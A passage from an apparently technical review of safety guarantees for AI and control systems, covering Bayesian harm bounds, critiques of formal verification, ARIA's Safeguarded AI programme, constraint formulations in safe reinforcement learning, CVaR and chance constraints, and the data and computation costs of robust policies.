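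Another approach is to keep many models and weight them by how well they explain the data. Calculating these weights exactly is usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest neural networks and sampling methods that approach the right answer as computation increases. A guarantee that holds only in the limit is weaker than one that holds now, because the approximation could be badly wrong when someone relies on it.

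The last is to monitor the system in use and hand over to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model, as the drone's filter did when a fan disturbed the air. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before extending it, which keeps n small. Switching to a backup suits a car, which can usually pull over, but does much less for DNA screening, where the first sign that the model was wrong could be an outbreak.

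### Bounding harm with competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives the guarantees that a collection of weighted theories can provide. Each theory i predicts the observations and gives a probability hᵢ that a proposed action causes harm. Bayes' rule updates the theory's prior probability P(i) to a posterior probability P(i | Z) after the observations Z. One unknown theory, i*, is true.

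Averaging hᵢ over the posterior can greatly underestimate the risk if the true theory still has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore first bound how much weight the true theory can lose. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δP(i*).

This holds for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior, like the gambler's money, doesn't grow on average from one observation to the next. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ.

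It follows that the true probability of harm is at most

max over i of [ P(i | Z) hᵢ ] / ( δ P(i*) ).

A second bound is often tighter. The guard discards theories whose posterior is below a cut-off α < δP(i*) and takes the highest hᵢ among the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is never discarded, so the true risk is at most this bound.

For example, suppose there are two theories about the cart with hot brakes. Under the first, which has a prior of 99%, every fast run has a 2% chance of tipping the cart. The second, with a prior of 1%, is the same except that a third fast run in a row has a 60% chance, because the brakes heat up. The log contains only single runs with time to cool in between, so both theories fit it equally well and their weights stay the same. The weighted average risk of a third fast run in a row is 2.6%, so a guard with a 5% limit would approve it.

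If the heat theory is true, that approval is a serious mistake. With δ = 5%, the true theory's posterior stays above 0.05%, so a cautious guard with a slightly lower cut-off keeps both theories, reports a risk of up to 60%, and blocks the third run. The first bound comes to about 40, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

If the heat theory is false, the guard forgoes the third run needlessly, and will keep doing so unless evidence comes from another source, such as a thermometer on the brakes. Where observations do distinguish the theories, caution sacrifices less, because the evidence needed to push a false theory below the cut-off grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

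The result assumes that the true theory is in the collection, that the posterior is exact, and that α is small enough. The last condition is hard to check because α depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody has identified. The first condition matters most. If no theory in the collection includes heat, every theory gives the third run a 2% risk and the guard approves it. The Bayesian bound accounts for uncertainty among the models under consideration but does not protect against misspecification.

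### Can anyone model the harm?

Critics doubt that physical or social harm can be modeled adequately. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the world is not such a system. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years, as well as data on their initial state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

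Dickson thinks misinformation is an even harder problem, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who repeats it and where. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Dickson illustrates what verification does achieve with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

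Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the biology in such proposals would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the obstacles are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That part of the argument is not decisive, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and current tools can still handle the ACAS Xu networks.

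Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are right, but neither shows that the resulting guarantee will be strong. They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately. But a guarantee requires a model that covers every route to harm. A system could carry out a dangerous plan using a model that is right about only one route, and it could cause an accident without an accurate model at all.

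One commenter objected that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes, since checking an order against certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, added that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that the physics of everyday life is already known. Others replied that engineers rely on separate approximations for each application and need experiments to find them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

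Much of this dispute is about whether a domain has a simple conservative limit. Keeping a drone away from a wall doesn't require simulating air molecules, because assuming a maximum wind speed is enough. For unfamiliar DNA sequences, the only comparable limit known is to refuse them all.

Another commenter pointed out that a proof can establish that a program does what its owner wants and resists attack. Proving that the program never harms anything else is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every other system the program might reach. For instance, a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server. Omohundro says he aims for the more tractable goal of protecting infrastructure, such as software and cryptographic keys, against attacks by AI.

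Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The proponents have no complete answer. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, lists this question among the open problems of the largest programme based on these ideas.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. These demonstrations were meant to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

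In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

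According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main focus, with £22 million for eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

The theory teams have worked on a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects for this work, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the language. Two of the funded researchers, Capucci and Myers, wrote a 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles into a stable state. Combining these functions could let engineers certify a large system from its parts.

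Some applied work continues outside cybersecurity. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. The University of Oxford (2025) announced an ARIA-funded project that uses PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, to test AI systems for business processes against safety benchmarks. The programme's output so far seems to be mostly theory, tools and models, with little sign of AI systems running physical processes under a guarantee.

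ARIA's stated reasons for the move to cybersecurity are the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks, not Dickson's criticism. But the move does take the programme to a domain where the world model can be unusually accurate, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the processor.

### Proofs by the million lines

Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Fonseca's *Full-stack verification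 is the new trend* reports that Clark Barrett, who worked on both Reluplex and the 2024 proposal, is involved in &Truth, a company that plans to prove AI-written software correct.

Nobody can read 1.5 million lines of proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof of any length, so people need to understand only the checker. They also expected AI to do most of the work of proving, and for software this is now happening. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected little help with models and specifications before superintelligence.

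As proofs become easier to produce, errors become more likely to lie in what people chose to prove and what they assumed. Ammann expects human effort to shift to auditing specifications and assumptions. Even for software, these include a model of the attacker and the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, which the proofs did not cover.

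## How the definitions relate and when they disagree

Someone has to choose a property before a verifier can prove it. Sometimes one property implies another, so a designer can prove whichever is easier. When neither implies the other, the two definitions can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

### Seven constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven conditions that researchers impose on a policy while it maximises its return. In the table, a run has steps t = 0 to T, cₜ is the cost of step t, and F is the set of failure states.

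| Constraint | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d | Average number of unsafe contacts in Safety Gym |
| State constraint | E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ in F) ] ≤ d | Average time a robot spends in a danger zone |
| Joint chance constraint | P( sₜ in F for some t ) ≤ δ | Probability that a drone hits a wall during a flight |
| Expected cost at each step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Average noise in each hour of the night |
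| Almost-sure total cost | P( Σ γᵗ cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 | Battery charge that a rover uses on a mission |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, fixed | P( cₜ ≤ d ) = 1 for every t | A drone that never touches a wall |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, changing | P( cₜ ≤ dₜ ) = 1 for every t | A car that obeys the speed limit on every road |

The first four conditions can allow some bad runs, while the last three allow none. About half of the methods in the survey use the first condition, largely because a total cost has the same mathematical form as a return.

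A joint chance constraint covers the whole run, which makes it much stricter than the same limit applied to each step separately. If a robot has a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps, and these failures are independent, about 63% of its runs will contain at least one failure.

### Converting one limit into another

One constraint can be transformed into another if some choice of costs and limits makes exactly the same policies acceptable under both. For example, the state constraint becomes a limit on expected total cost if every step in a failure state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0.

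An almost-sure limit on a total is equivalent to a limit on each step if the system tracks how much remains. For example, a rover that has used 7 of its 10 units of charge can use at most 3 on its next step. It stays within the total if and only if no step uses more than the remaining charge. With a discount factor γ, the remaining amount is divided by γ after each step because later use counts for less.

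Limits at each step are easier to enforce, but they can leave a system with no permitted action. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that has 0.1 of its limit left when every available action would use 0.5. The paper's method assumes that the system can always make an emergency stop and return to its starting state. A drone in mid-air can't do this, so its safety filter has to account for later steps.

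The survey makes a similar conversion for expected costs, but the limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Suppose a run has two steps and the expected total cost may not exceed 0.1. One acceptable policy has an expected cost of 0.1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another does the reverse. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 0.1 at each step, so they also allow a policy with an expected total of 0.2. The two constraints are therefore equivalent only if the limits can change with the policy.

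### From unsafe visits to the probability of failure

One constraint is a conservative approximation of another if every policy that meets the first also meets the second. Designers often need such an approximation for the joint chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly because it is not a sum of costs over steps.

Let N be the number of steps that a run spends in failure states. A run that contains a failure has N ≥ 1, and any other run has N = 0. The indicator of a failure is therefore never larger than N, and taking averages gives

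P( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[N].

By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no more than the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. If that expected number is at most 0.05, the probability of failure is at most 5%. The converse is false. A drone that enters a danger zone on 1% of flights and stays for 20 steps each time meets a 5% limit on the probability of failure, but it averages 0.2 unsafe steps per flight, which exceeds a limit of 0.05.

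The two quantities are equal if only the first failure in a run counts, which a designer can arrange by recording in the state whether a failure has already happened. However, this gives a policy that uses the record no incentive to leave the unsafe region after entering it, because further unsafe steps add no penalty.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the return lost through the union bound. Over T + 1 steps, a policy that spends at most a share δ/(T + 1) of its time in failure states has a failure probability of at most δ. In the other direction, a policy with a failure probability of at most δ spends at most a share δ of its time there, because even a failing run cannot be unsafe for more than its whole length. The best return under the joint chance constraint must therefore lie between the best returns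 under these two limits on unsafe time. They differ by at most

λ δ T/(T + 1),

where λ is the price of the stricter limit, meaning the rate at which the best return rises as that limit loosens.

With 100 steps and δ = 5%, the two limits on unsafe time are 0.05% and 5%. If return rises by 2 points for each extra percentage point of unsafe time allowed at the stricter limit, the substitution lowers return by at most 9.9 points. This loss shrinks to zero as δ does, unless the rate rises at the same time.

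The union bound counts every unsafe step equally, but most learning algorithms discount later ones. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the resulting error. They limit the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to δ times the average of γᵗ over the run. Each unsafe step has a weight of at least γᵀ, so the undiscounted number is at most 1/γᵀ times the discounted one. With the union bound, this gives

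P( failure ) ≤ δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over t = 0 to T.

The guaranteed limit on the probability of failure exceeds δ by at most δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ), which is zero without discounting. For 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the limit is 8.6%. For 500 steps, the episode length the team used to train a humanoid robot, the same γ would give a limit of 150%, which guarantees nothing, while γ = 0.999 would give 6.5%. The designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the permitted number of unsafe steps by κ, which makes the constraint more conservative.

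Mestres and colleagues accepted this error because learning tended to stall when they used the joint chance constraint itself. It may have stalled because a single signal per run gives the algorithm little to learn from. They also note that safety in practice was better than their bounds suggest.

### From the tail to the probability of failure

A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also implies a chance constraint. Let C be the total cost of a run, so that the worst outcomes are the highest costs. If more than a fraction α of runs cost more than d, then the worst fraction α all cost more than d, and so does their average. A CVaR of at most d at level α therefore guarantees that

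P( C > d ) ≤ α.

This is useful because the set of decisions that meet a chance constraint can have an awkward, non-convex shape, which makes it hard to find the best one. In many problems the CVaR limit gives a convex set. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, proved that it is also the tightest limit in a large family. Each member of the family uses a convex, non-decreasing function ψ that is never negative and equals 1 at zero. Since ψ is at least 1 whenever C exceeds d,

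P( C > d ) ≤ E[ ψ( (C − d)/t ) ] for every t > 0.

It is therefore enough to keep the right-hand side at or below α for some t. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so ψ(x) is at least 1 + ax, where a is the slope of ψ at zero. Since ψ(x) is also at least zero, the smallest possible choice is the larger of 1 + ax and 0. Rescaling t removes a, and the condition is then the same as the CVaR limit.

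If costs are never negative, a strict enough limit on the mean also limits both the CVaR and the probability of a high cost. The worst fraction α of runs contributes α × CVaR to the mean, and the remaining runs cannot reduce it. A mean of at most αd therefore ensures a CVaR of at most d. For example, limiting the mean to 0.25 keeps the probability of a cost above 25 under 1%.

How much stricter a CVaR limit is than the chance constraint depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose a supplier chooses a capacity that demand should exceed only with probability α. If demand is exponential with a mean of 1, the chance constraint requires a capacity of 4.6 at α = 1% and the CVaR limit requires 5.6, or 22% more. When α is one in a million, they require 13.8 and 14.8, a difference of 7%. But if the probability that demand exceeds z is 1/z², the CVaR limit doubles the required capacity at every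 α.

Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved that this pattern holds generally under certain regularity conditions. As α shrinks, the relative extra cost becomes negligible for light tails and approaches a constant factor for heavy ones. The same is true when a designer uses the union bound to combine several requirements, such as meeting demand at every point in a power network. The CVaR solution is roughly proportional to the best one, so a simple search that scales it back comes close to the optimum.

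These implications hold for any probability distribution, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit under every model in an uncertainty set also meets the corresponding chance constraint under every model in the set.

### Two policies compared

No such implication helps in choosing between the following two policies for a delivery drone. Policy A flies the drone so fast that it damages the parcel on 10% of flights, at a cost of 1. Policy B never damages a parcel but crashes the drone on 0.1% of flights, at a cost of 50.

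| Measure of harm | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| Probability of any harm | 10% | 0.1% | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% of flights | 1 | 5 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 50 | A |
| Worst mean if 1 percentage point of probability can move to the bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.55 | A |

B's CVaR averages the 0.1% of flights that crash with 0.9% that have zero loss. In the last row, the probability of damage can rise to 11% and the probability of a crash to 1.1%.

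The first four rows describe the same known probabilities and costs, so two people who accept these can still disagree about which policy is safer, and more data would not settle it. The last row is partly a question of evidence because it depends on how far off the estimated probabilities could be. B has the lower mean under the estimated probabilities, but if up to about 0.1 percentage points of probability can move, the two worst-case means are equal, and beyond that A is better.

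Each definition also has a setting that can reverse the ranking of A and B. If only costs above 10 count as failures, A never fails and B does. If CVaR is averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 1%, A's is still 1 but B's falls to 0.5, so B is better. If a crash costs more than 100 instead of 50, A has the lower mean.

### Reasons for choosing a definition

The case for the mean is strongest for someone responsible for many flights. Over 100,000 independent flights, A would cost about 10,000 and B about 5,000, and chance variation is far too small to reverse the order. Over only 100 flights, A would cost about 10, whereas B would probably cost nothing but has a 9.5% chance of at least one crash. An owner who makes only 100 flights and cannot afford a loss of 50 can reasonably prefer A.

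Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whose perspective a machine should take. Thoma argues that designers and regulators, who control many similar choices at once, should want risk-neutral machines because the total outcome is almost certainly better. Individual users may reasonably be risk-averse, and a machine that acts on their behalf should reflect that. The argument for risk neutrality weakens if failures have a common cause, because the average outcome over many choices is then no longer nearly certain. For example, a faulty software update could crash hundreds of drones on the same day.

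Thoma considers two arguments for taking the user's perspective. If users are responsible for what their machines do, it seems unfair to hold them to choices that make sense only in aggregate. People also reasonably disagree about moral trade-offs, so there is reason to let each user decide. But letting users choose their own settings can leave everyone worse off. Each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone choose a more altruistic one.

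Majumdar and Pavone consider the mean justifiable when costs have no long tail, but doubt that passengers would be happy that a car does not crash on average. A designer can raise the cost of a crash until the mean gives sensible results, but they warn that this can turn into "cost function hacking". They accept worst-case limits for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on its planned path, but applied to driving, such a limit would prevent the car from driving at all.

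Chance constraints are a compromise when ruling out every failure would be impractical or impossible. They suit events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues point to Mars rovers, where one violation may be catastrophic and safety on average is not enough. CVaR is a better choice when failures vary widely in severity, and a worst-case mean is better when the probabilities are uncertain.

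Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people assess risks in the relevant setting. This leaves open whose assessments to use. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises the same question for AI agents that act for a user, because the developer also has interests and moral duties that a reckless agent would affect.

A regulator can also impose several limits at once. A 1% limit on the probability of any harm excludes A, and a limit of 2 on the CVaR of the worst 1% excludes B. The manufacturer would then have to find a third policy that meets both, and if none exists, the regulator would have to decide which limit to relax.

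## What guarantees cost in performance, data and computation

A regulator deciding which limit to relax needs to know how each one affects return, data requirements and computation. If the nominal model is exactly right, a policy with a guarantee usually earns less return than the best policy without one, as happened with shields and with noise added to observations. A guarantee can also require more data or more computation. These effects do not always occur together. Some robust policies take fewer samples to learn than ordinary ones, and a large reduction in risk can lower return very little.

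### A budget for errors

Protecting against the worst value of every uncertain number at once sacrifices a lot of performance and is often unnecessary, because independent errors partly cancel out. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a budget for errors instead. Suppose a lorry with a weight limit carries n items, and each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to a known amount. The planner chooses a number Γ and requires the load to stay within the limit even if any Γ items are as heavy as possible and the rest match their estimates. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal plan, and setting it to n gives full protection.

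More than Γ items may turn out heavy, but others will then probably be light. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that the load exceeds the limit is at most

exp( −Γ²/(2n) ).

With 200 items, a budget Γ of 35 gives a bound of 4.7%, whereas full protection requires a Γ of 200. The budget needed for a 5% bound grows only with the square root of the number of items, so it covers 55% of 20 items, 17% of 200, and 1.7% of 20,000.

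The proof is short when all items have the same maximum error. Let zᵢ be the error of item i as a fraction of that maximum. The load can then exceed the limit only if the zᵢ sum to more than Γ. For any θ > 0, the probability of this is at most exp(−θΓ) times the product of the averages of exp(θzᵢ). Each average is at most exp(θ²/2), because zᵢ is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1. The bound is therefore exp(−θΓ + nθ²/2), which is smallest at θ = Γ/n.

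Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. There were 200 items, and each weight could be off by 10%. The best selection for the nominal weights was worth 5,592, and full protection lowered this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With a Γ of 36.8, the loss was only about 1.5%, and a tighter version of the bound put the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.6%.

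The loss in performance is this small only if the errors in the weights are independent. If there is a 10% chance that the scale reads every weight 10% too low, a load planned with a Γ of 35 will exceed the limit at least 10% of the time, whatever probability the formula gives. Shared causes of error raised the same problem in the hospital study.

### Computation

The budget looks hard to compute, because there are about 10³⁹ ways to choose which 35 of 200 items are heavy. But if eᵢ is the largest possible error of item i, the sum of the Γ largest errors equals

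min over z ≥ 0 of [ Γz + Σ max(eᵢ − z, 0) ].

This is closely related to the formula that makes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) easy to optimise. It replaces the 10³⁹ cases with one extra unknown, z, and a few linear constraints per item, so a linear program stays linear.

Robust planning in an MDP also takes little computation when the uncertainty sets are rectangular, but the resulting policy often has a lower return because it guards against combinations of errors that the data rule out.

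### How many samples a robust policy needs

Early results suggested that learning a policy for many models takes more data than learning one for a single model. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) proved that a certain number of samples is enough, but that number was larger than the known requirement for ordinary learning by a factor of at least S/(1 − γ), where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. They could not tell whether robust learning needs the extra samples or whether the gap came from their method of proof.

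Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the answer depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. They assumed a simulator that produces equally many samples for every state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1. The goal is a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. With A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning needs

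SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

samples. Suppose the set contains all transition probabilities within a total variation distance σ of the nominal ones, which means that an adversary can move up to σ of the probability from some outcomes to others. The requirement is then

SA / ( (1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε² ),

which is never more than for ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller. Shi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

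Robust learning is cheaper here because the adversary makes the states more alike. Let M be the worst-case value of the best state and m that of the worst. At every step, the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability σ, so M is at most 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm]. The worst state is worth at least γm, because no next state can be worse than m. Subtracting gives

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γσ).

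For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, values differ by at most 9.2, whereas in ordinary learning they can differ by up to 100. A mistake about where an action leads therefore has a smaller effect, and fewer samples are needed to reduce that effect below ε.

Shi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes "almost for free" in this case, but the two sample sizes are for different tasks. The smaller sample is enough to find a policy whose worst case is nearly optimal, but that policy may be far from the best one for the nominal model. The samples also come from the simulator, so they provide no evidence that reality lies within σ of the simulator.

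The chi-squared distance gives the opposite result. With a radius of 1, learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.99. This distance adds up squared relative changes in probability, so a small absolute change to a rare event counts heavily.

An example with two outcomes shows why. If the nominal chance of a crash is p, an adversary with a chi-squared radius of 1 can raise it to p + √(p(1 − p)). That is 11% for p = 1% and 16% for p = 2%, so an error of one percentage point in estimating p changes the worst case by five points. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst cases are 11% and 12%, which differ by only one point.

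Learning from a fixed log is harder than learning with a simulator. For a fixed log, Shi and colleagues replace SA, the number of state-action pairs, with one divided by the rarest pair's share of the data. If there are 1,000 pairs and the rarest accounts for one record in 100,000, learning takes 100 times as much data as with the simulator. *ORVIT* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns online without a simulator. For chi-squared sets, the algorithm's sample requirement also grows in proportion to the radius.

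### Results from 2026

The bounds for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence have changed greatly since 2022, when the bound contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, closed most of the remaining gap between the number of samples known to be sufficient and the number known to be necessary. The number required is the same as for ordinary learning when the radius is very small, but it can depend on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p, when the radius is larger.

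Once the radius reaches log(1/p), the number of samples required falls to about SA/p and no longer depends on ε. At that size the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so the planner needs only the set of possible transitions, as with a classical shield. If p is one in 1,000, observing every possible transition takes on the order of 1,000 samples per state and action, while ordinary learning at γ = 0.99 needs about a million for an ε of 1. Fewer samples are needed because the planner ignores the transition probabilities, which usually makes the policy extremely conservative.

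| Uncertainty set, with γ = 0.99 | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.01 or less | About the same |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | One tenth |
| Total variation, radius 0.5 | One fiftieth |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | About 100 times |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 1, rarest transition 0.1% | Hundreds of times, perhaps 1,000 |

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, qualified the favourable result for total variation. They studied systems that run indefinitely, where the goal is a high average reward per step. Let H₀ be the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under the nominal model, and H the same quantity for the robust problem. The best robust average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal one. If the tolerated error ε is larger than σH₀, robustness needs no extra data, and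 the requirement is about SA × min(H₀, H)/ε². If ε is smaller, the requirement rises by SA × σH²/ε².

When H₀ and H are both 100 and σ is 0.1, the extra term makes the total 11 times as large. This is consistent with the earlier result because Yang and colleagues allow the radius to be smaller than σ for some states and actions. If the radius were σ everywhere, the argument about M and m would limit H to 1/σ, and the extra term could not exceed SA × H/ε². An uneven radius is realistic because engineers often trust a simulator more in some conditions than in others.

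### The least conservative set

Designers can choose among many shapes of set, and one is optimal by a criterion defined in *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017). In the paper's setting, a planner sees T independent samples, chooses a decision and predicts its expected cost. Disappointment occurs if the true expected cost is higher than the prediction. The probability of disappointment must fall at least as fast as exp(−rT) as T grows, whatever the true distribution, and the optimal method is the one with the lowest predictions that meets this requirement.

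The answer is to predict the worst expected cost over all distributions p that satisfy

D(f‖p) ≤ r,

where f contains the observed frequencies and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. The planner then picks the decision with the lowest prediction. Van Parys and colleagues did not assume that the method had to be a worst case over a set. They allowed any continuous function of the observed frequencies, and the worst case emerged as the best choice.

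This follows from Sanov's theorem, by which data from a distribution p look like f with probability roughly exp(−T D(f‖p)). If a method predicts a cost below the worst case for data that look like f, the true cost exceeds that prediction under some distribution p with D(f‖p) < r. Data that look like f occur under p with a probability that shrinks more slowly than exp(−rT), and they lead to disappointment each time, so the method violates the requirement.

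The order of f and p matters. If a log of 20 fast runs of the cart contains no tips and r is 0.15, the set includes every tipping rate up to 14%. If the order were reversed, as in the sets that Wang and colleagues study, the set would include only a rate of zero for any finite r.

For small r, the margin between the prediction and the average cost in the data is about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the costs. Setting exp(−rT) to 5% requires r to be about 3/T, which gives a margin of 2.4 standard deviations divided by √T. With 100 possible outcomes, a set of this size would not be a confidence region, because it would almost never contain the true distribution. The prediction for a decision fixed in advance would still be high enough about 99% of the time in a large sample. Requiring the set to contain the true distribution, as in the certificate for robust MDPs, can therefore be much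 more conservative than necessary.

The theorem assumes a finite number of outcomes, a closed and bounded set of decisions, and costs that vary continuously with the decision. It concerns only the rate at which disappointment becomes rare, so with a small sample and many decisions to choose from, disappointment can be considerably more common than exp(−rT). A designer who knows more about the distribution, for instance that similar outcomes have similar probabilities, may do better.

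If r stays fixed, the margin never shrinks, so the decision can remain too cautious even with unlimited data. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that Bennouna and Van Parys removed this defect in 2021 by accepting a slower decline in disappointment. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (Salač, Kupper and Sutter, 2025) extends the theory to Markov chains and to data from several sources that each differ slightly from the conditions of use. With data from such sources, some uncertainty remains however much the planner collects, so a permanent margin is appropriate.

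### Choosing the size of the set

The designer must choose r, since the theory does not specify it. According to Salač and colleagues, most researchers choose the size of the set by cross-validation, trying several sizes on data held back from the optimisation. This often works well but has no rigorous guarantee. Other designers pick a conventional level such as 95%.

In *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) propose estimating the consequences of each set size before choosing one. Conformal risk control normally starts from a permitted level of risk and finds a set that meets it. Their method, CREME, starts from a set and estimates both the share of outcomes that fall outside it and the regret, meaning how much worse the robust decision performs than the best decision in hindsight.

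Both estimates use the same formula. If the average loss over n past cases is L and no loss can exceed B, the estimate is

(nL + B)/(n + 1).

Suppose 12 of 99 past outcomes fell outside the set. With B = 1, the estimated miss rate is (12 + 1)/100, or 13%. If the average regret was $40 and the largest possible regret is $500, the estimated regret is $44.60. Repeating this for many set sizes gives a curve that shows the designer how much money a higher miss rate would save.

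Choosing a point on the curve because its estimates look good makes those estimates too optimistic, for the same reason that the planner with ten ramps was misled. Zhou and Zhu therefore draw the curve from one half of the data and recompute the estimates for the chosen size from the other half.

The basic guarantee is only that the estimate is high enough on average over many data sets, so a particular estimate can still be too low. This guarantee is easy to achieve, since even the plain average L is correct on average. Zhou and Zhu also give a version that holds with a chosen probability, but it requires independent cases, and at 95% it would add 16.5 percentage points to the 13% in the example.

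The researchers tested CREME on four problems, including choosing a portfolio, finding a shortest route, and the newsvendor problem of how much stock to order before demand is known. Three standard methods with a target miss rate of 5% had low miss rates but high regret, while CREME came close to the best compromise. The comparison favours CREME somewhat, because the researchers defined the best compromise by a weighting of misses and regret that the other methods did not use. Drawing a curve took at most about five seconds.

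A miss matters more in some problems than in others. A newsvendor who misjudges demand loses a few sales, so it is sensible to accept more misses to lower the average cost. If a miss means a pedestrian was outside the predicted circle, average regret is a poor guide unless it includes the harm of a collision. Including that harm makes B very large, and the estimate then requires far more data.

### When a guarantee improves real performance

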